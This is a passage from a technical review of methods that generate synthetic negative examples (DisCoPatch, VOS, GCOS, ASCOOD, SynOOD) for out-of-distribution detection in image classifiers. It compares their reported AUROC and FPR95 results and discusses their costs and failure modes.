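The adversarial scheme of 2019 used a VAE's flawed samples as negatives. Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, apply a similar idea to ImageNet photographs. They train a VAE and a discriminator together on patches of 64 × 64 pixels:

1. The VAE encodes a real patch and decodes it again, which gives a reconstruction.
2. The VAE also decodes a representation drawn at random from its prior, which gives a generated patch.
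3. The discriminator learns to separate real patches from both kinds of negative, with an ordinary cross-entropy loss.
4. The VAE receives an extra loss that falls when the discriminator takes its patches for real ones.

The last step pulls the negatives towards the data as training goes on. Their distance from the data depends on how good the VAE becomes and on the weights of its loss terms, so no setting fixes it directly. The discriminator trains on ImageNet patches without class labels. At test time it normalises 64 patches of a photograph with their own mean and variance, scores them, and averages the results.

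Reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, while generated patches often have the wrong amount of it. Caetano and colleagues expect the discriminator to learn a narrow range of normal detail from both kinds of negative together. Detail is the kind of cue that made premise 4 doubtful earlier, because sharpness has little to do with content.

DisCoPatch nevertheless performed well. On near-OOD data, its AUROC was 0.958 for SSB-hard and 0.943 for NINCO, two datasets of classes that are not among ImageNet's thousand. The best scores among the other detectors were 0.894 and 0.937. On three far-OOD datasets it scored 0.991, 0.964 and 0.944, slightly below the best detectors. It also separated corrupted ImageNet photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

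DisCoPatch's discriminator is surprisingly good at detecting new classes, given that it uses no class labels. Like SAFE, it may partly detect differences in image quality between datasets, and the result on corrupted photographs shows how sensitive it is to these differences. This sensitivity means it will also reject a blurred photograph of a horse when horses are one of its training classes, which may or may not be what its user wants. The comparison also doesn't show how much the negatives contributed, because DisCoPatch differs from the other detectors in architecture and normalisation as well.

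### Rare points in feature space

Du and colleagues avoid generating images, which they consider hard to optimise, and make negatives from the encoder's features. Their method, VOS, works as follows:

1. For each class, fit a Gaussian to the features of up to 1,000 recent training objects. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share a covariance.
2. Draw 10,000 points from that Gaussian.
3. Keep the point with the lowest density as a negative.

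The loss uses the energy, a score computed from the classifier's outputs f₁ to f_K for the known classes:

E(z) = −log Σ exp(f_k(z))

Confident predictions have low energy. A small network φ converts the energy into the log odds that an object is an outlier, and training adds the logistic loss

log(1 + exp(−φ(E(v)))) + log(1 + exp(φ(E(x))))

where v is a negative and x the features of a real object. The encoder is the backbone of an object detector, which trains on its ordinary task at the same time. The negatives enter only in the last third of training, when the features already separate the classes reasonably well.

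The least likely of 10,000 points drawn from the fitted Gaussian is still close to the data. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a draw to its class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. With 1,024 features, a typical draw lies about 32 units from the mean and the farthest of 10,000 about 34.7, only 8% farther. If real features followed the fitted Gaussian exactly, this negative would be a rare inlier.

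Du and colleagues compared VOS with other negatives, using VOC as inliers and MS-COCO as outliers. The table includes the noise results mentioned earlier. The candidate boxes are regions the object detector proposes that match no labelled object.

| Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 0.837 |
| Candidate boxes, chosen at random | 0.660 |
| Candidate boxes that clearly show background | 0.773 |
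| Features of real objects with added noise | 0.680 |
| Pure Gaussian noise | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |

Using candidate boxes or noisy features as negatives worked worse than using none. Du and colleagues think the boxes failed because they are too close to the inliers, and boxes that more clearly showed background did better. But pure noise, probably the easiest negative here, gave nearly half of VOS's gain over the energy score. The remaining 0.027 difference between noise and VOS is about twice the standard deviation of VOS's score over three runs, so it is probably real but not large. These results suggest that negatives at an intermediate distance work better than the closest ones available.

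A second experiment varied the number t of low-density points that VOS keeps for each class. Raising t from 1 to 10 lowered AUROC from 0.834 to 0.743. This drop is weak evidence against close negatives. A higher t admits points nearer the class mean, but by the calculation above the cut-off moves only from about 34.7 to 34.2, so the tenfold increase in the number of negatives is a more likely cause. The results were also erratic, with an FPR95 of 70% at t = 4, 60% at t = 8 and 76% at t = 10.

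The outliers in this second experiment were VOC photographs with speckle noise. This let Du and colleagues avoid tuning on their real test outliers, but the best setting for detecting speckles may not be the best for detecting unfamiliar objects.

VOS also works with ordinary classifiers. With one network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with the energy score, it raised the average AUROC over six far-OOD sets from 0.919 to 0.941 and lowered FPR95 from 33% to 25%. The gains were smaller with a second network.

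### A shell around each class

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, object that a Gaussian may describe the features badly, so that its rare points overlap with real features or land in irrelevant regions. Their method, GCOS, chooses a direction and a distance separately:

1. For each class, compute the principal components of the features, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the features vary along them.
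2. Set aside the leading components that account for 90% of the variance. Real features hardly vary in the remaining directions.
3. Start at the class mean and move along one of these remaining directions, or along the average of several.
4. Stop at a random point between two distances, where the Mahalanobis distance equals the 95th and the 99th percentile for held-out inliers.

The two percentiles define a shell meant to exclude both negatives that look like inliers and negatives that are trivial to reject. GCOS sets the distance from these percentiles rather than from how hard each negative is for the classifier, so it partly avoids the circularity in premise 4. The distance still depends on the encoder, because GCOS measures it in the features of the network being trained, which in the main experiments is a small convolutional classifier with 128 features.

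The loss is

max(0, S(x) − S(v) + m)

where S is a strangeness score based on the energy and m is a margin that adapts to each batch. It is zero once the negative v scores higher than the inlier x by at least m. (The printed formula for S has the opposite sign to the energy score used at test time, presumably by mistake.)

A negative in the shell can still be easy to recognise, so here too total distance does not determine difficulty. If the 128 features were Gaussian, the shell would run from about 12.5 to 13.0 units. An inlier reaches that distance by being slightly unusual in many directions at once. A negative that moves along a single component is average in 127 directions and more than 12 standard deviations out in the last one, where no inlier would be.

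Karzanov and Detyniecki focus on near-OOD data. The table lists AUROCs for training without negatives, with VOS and with GCOS. The last column shows the mean AUROC of five more GCOS runs with different random seeds.

| Inliers | Outliers | None | VOS | GCOS | GCOS, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in a fixed colour | Digits in other colours | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
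| Intact products | Damaged products | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Retinas graded for diabetic damage | Other eye diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.792 | 0.766 |

In the main comparison, GCOS beat VOS on all four tasks. GCOS's average over five runs was below VOS's score on digits and dogs, although VOS might also have scored lower with more runs. GCOS's advantage on products and retinas is better supported. VOS made detection considerably worse on products, which shows that using negatives in feature space can be worse than using none.

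GCOS and VOS use different losses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the negatives. When both used VOS's loss, replacing VOS's negatives with GCOS's raised AUROC on retinas from 0.705 to about 0.80. The change made almost no difference on dogs. On digits, AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.932, which is within the variation between runs.

The same comparison on CIFAR gave less encouraging results. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each serve as the near-OOD set for the other. The far-OOD column averages AUROC over scenes, textures and cropped LSUN images.

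| Inliers | Negatives | Loss | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | VOS | 0.871 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | GCOS | VOS | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | GCOS | GCOS | 0.825 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS | VOS | 0.765 | 0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | GCOS | VOS | 0.761 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | GCOS | GCOS | 0.725 | 0.805 |

With the same loss, the carefully placed negatives did worse than VOS's on CIFAR-10 and about as well on CIFAR-100. The complete GCOS method had the lowest near-OOD score on both datasets, although near-OOD detection is its stated purpose. Karzanov and Detyniecki varied several settings but not the two percentiles, so their results do not show whether a closer or more distant shell would work better.

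### Damaging the part that defines the class

A photograph of a duck on a lake stops being a photograph of a duck if something destroys the duck and leaves the lake. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, uses the classifier itself to find the pixels to destroy. The method, ASCOOD, makes a negative in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient G of the classifier's output for the correct class with respect to every pixel value of the image x.
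2. Keep the largest values of G, typically the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
3. Add the result to the image, which gives x′ = x + αG.

The strength α controls how far the negative is from the original. If α is too small, the image still shows a duck, so the negative is an inlier. Early in training, the gradient may also pick out the wrong pixels, because the classifier has not yet learned which features define a duck.

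Adding the gradient raises the classifier's output for the correct class, at least for small steps. Regmi's negatives are therefore roughly the reverse of SAFE's. The image becomes a worse picture of a duck while the network becomes more confident that it shows one, which should make the negatives hard. Training then combines the usual classification loss with a KL term that pushes the network towards equal class probabilities on the negatives, as in Lee and colleagues' confidence loss. It also standardises each feature vector, which limits the vector's length and so reduces overconfidence.

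The main tests use a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to recognise 90 types of aircraft or 150 types of car. The near-OOD images show 10 other types of aircraft or 46 other types of car. The far-OOD results come from the preprint of the same work, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024). The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

| Change to the class-defining pixels | Aircraft, near | Aircraft, far | Cars, near | Cars, far |
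|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 0.839 / 48% | 0.997 / 1.2% | 0.854 / 64% | 0.996 / 2.1% |
| Subtract the gradient | 0.836 / 50% | 0.997 / 1.3% | 0.863 / 60% | 0.996 / 2.0% |
| Add the gradient | 0.898 / 48% | 0.998 / 0.6% | 0.919 / 41% | 0.988 / 4.3% |

For a given image and network, adding and subtracting the gradient move the image the same distance in pixels. Over a whole training run the match is only approximate, because the two networks become different as they train. The main difference is that the classifier is more confident about one result than the other. The comparison therefore varies difficulty while holding closeness nearly fixed, which is roughly the reverse of the experiment proposed earlier. The harder negatives raised near-OOD AUROC by about 0.06 on both datasets. On far-OOD data, they made little difference for aircraft and were slightly worse for cars.

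Without negatives, the outlier scores that ASCOOD uses gave near-OOD AUROCs of 0.851 for aircraft and 0.868 for cars. Shuffling and subtraction were therefore no better than ordinary training. VOS did not help either, with AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.864, compared with 0.858 and 0.868 for the plain energy score.

The direction of the damage mattered much more than whether it was restricted to the class-defining pixels. When Regmi kept 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or all of the gradient values, near-OOD AUROC stayed between 0.883 and 0.898 for aircraft and between 0.910 and 0.919 for cars. Since the gradient is largest on the important pixels, keeping all of it may add little damage to the background.

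The gradient did not work best on every dataset. The final version of ASCOOD shuffles randomly chosen pixels for CIFAR-10 and class-defining pixels for CIFAR-100. It adds Gaussian noise for a set of celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts by whether the person has grey hair. With bald men as the outliers for that set, ASCOOD's AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.825 for the energy score.

The CIFAR results are hard to reconcile with premise 3. Shuffled pixels should be easy negatives, and the encoders were trained from scratch. Yet average AUROC over five far-OOD sets was 0.983 for CIFAR-10 and 0.914 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.928 and 0.868 for Outlier Exposure with real photographs from Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the gain also depended on centring the feature vectors. When Regmi kept the shuffled negatives but only rescaled the vectors to a fixed length, without centring them first,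 AUROC fell to 0.853, below Outlier Exposure.

ASCOOD's clearest success was on photographs of water birds and land birds, where most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The outliers showed the same kinds of background without a bird. AUROC rose from 0.777 with the energy score to 0.975 with ASCOOD, and FPR95 fell from 59% to 11%. The negatives closely match the outliers, because both keep the background and lack a recognisable bird. They satisfy the third condition from the previous section almost perfectly, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of outliers.

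### Generated images steered towards the boundary

A diffusion model can replace the object in a photograph with something else and keep the rest realistic. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to make negatives for ImageNet. Their method is called SynOOD:

1. A language model that accepts images lists what a training photograph contains apart from its main object. For a panda, the list might include bamboo, leaves and a railing.
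2. A diffusion model adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, with the list as its prompt.
3. A separate classifier computes an energy-based loss for the new image.
4. The gradient of this loss changes the added noise, and the diffusion model generates the image again. SynOOD repeats this three times.

The amount of noise in step 2 limits how much the result can differ from the original. SynOOD uses a strength of 0.6, where 1 would keep almost nothing of the photograph. The gradient then adjusts the image's position relative to the classifier's boundary. Li and colleagues describe this adjustment as gradually removing the panda. But the formula as printed makes the image look more familiar to the classifier, so the prompt would have to remove the panda.

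The detector builds on CLIP, a pair of encoders that give images and matching captions similar representations. It compares an image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 outside labels, which name other things. It treats the image as an inlier if the known classes account for a high share of the total similarity. SynOOD keeps the image encoder frozen and trains only a projection layer on top of it. The loss pulls real photographs towards their class names and generated ones towards the most suitable outside label. In a separate stage, SynOOD adjusts the representations of about half of the outside labels.

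To test the steering, Li and colleagues replaced the steered images with images the diffusion model generated directly from the outside labels. The table gives average AUROC and FPR95 over four sets of outliers: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures. Without any generated images, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR95 of 25%.

| Generated images | Projection layer only | Projection layer and labels |
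|---|---|---|
| From outside labels | 0.949 / 23% | 0.950 / 22% |
| Steered | 0.962 / 17% | 0.970 / 14% |

This is good evidence that realistic content is not enough. Images from outside labels are also realistic outliers, but they improved AUROC by less than a third as much as the steered images did. However, the two kinds of outlier differ in more than their distance from the boundary. Each steered image starts from a training photograph and keeps much of its background and style, so the network can't separate steered images from training photographs by style alone. Testing a version with the same starting photographs and prompts but no gradient steps would show what the steering adds.

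The improvement was also uneven. FPR95 fell from 36% to 12% on one collection of scenes but stayed at about 20% on the other.

On the OpenOOD benchmark, SynOOD's near-boundary negatives helped mostly with far-OOD data, where AUROC rose from 0.943 to 0.962 and FPR95 fell from 26% to 17%. On near-OOD data, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.776 and FPR95 fell from 75% to 72%. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet did better on near-OOD data without such negatives, with AUROCs of up to 0.822, but they used 1.2 million photographs, while SynOOD used about 50,000.

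SynOOD gives every generated image an outside label, so a picture that still shows the original object becomes a mislabelled inlier. One published example turns a cheeseburger into its separate ingredients, laid out against the same background, and it is debatable whether this is still a cheeseburger. Detection improved as the number of generated images rose to about 50,000, then declined slightly as more were added. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to adjusting too many of the outside labels.

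### Costs and failures

Training on near-manifold negatives need not make a classifier less accurate. ASCOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 76.6%, against 77.3% for ordinary training, but on aircraft and cars it was more than a percentage point higher than ordinary training. VOS, at its normal setting, left the object detector's accuracy unchanged.

The weight of the loss on negatives matters a lot, however. When Du and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the detector's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds and names objects, fell from 48.7 to 36.4, and its AUROC on noisy photographs fell from 0.834 to 0.575. Even a weight of 0.15 lowered AUROC to 0.775. For ASCOOD, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports that raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced AUROC on cars to exactly 0.5 for both near-OOD and far-OOD data. It lists hardly any loss of accuracy, but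 the accuracy figures for different weights are identical to those in another table for different shares of pixels, so they may be a copying error.

Negatives that overlap with the data can do harm at any weight. Du and colleagues also used as negatives blends of two training objects, which still contain much of what makes each object familiar. AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64, and mean average precision fell by 2 to 4.6 points relative to VOS.

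The amount of computation varies widely. VOS only has to draw points from a Gaussian. With 100 classes, GCOS takes about 0.38 seconds per batch to make negatives, or roughly ten minutes per 1,600 batches, and the time grows in proportion to the number of classes. SynOOD needs up to 3 million denoising steps for 50,000 images, but adds less than 2 milliseconds per image at test time.

Choosing the settings is a bigger problem for someone who does not know what outliers to expect. Regmi varies the kind of negative, its strength and the outlier score by dataset, and tunes hyperparameters on validation sets of outliers. Noise, shuffled pixels and gradients each worked best on at least one dataset, and the inliers alone do not indicate which to use.

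Some of the gains disappear with stronger encoders. In the results Li and colleagues list for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, VOS had a lower AUROC than the plain energy score on all four sets of outliers, averaging 0.912 compared with 0.915. On the two smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, VOS was ahead by 0.022 and 0.008. When Karzanov and Detyniecki fine-tuned a pretrained network on 100 ImageNet classes, GCOS and VOS were almost equal on far-OOD data, at 0.943 and 0.941.

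Changing the encoder can affect detection as much as changing the negatives. For VOS with driving scenes as inliers and OpenImages as outliers, a newer backbone raised AUROC from 0.885 to 0.921. SynOOD's gain was similar across three versions of CLIP, at 0.028, 0.023 and 0.028. But SynOOD uses a diffusion model and a language model trained on far more than ImageNet, so its negatives may contain information that the training photographs do not.
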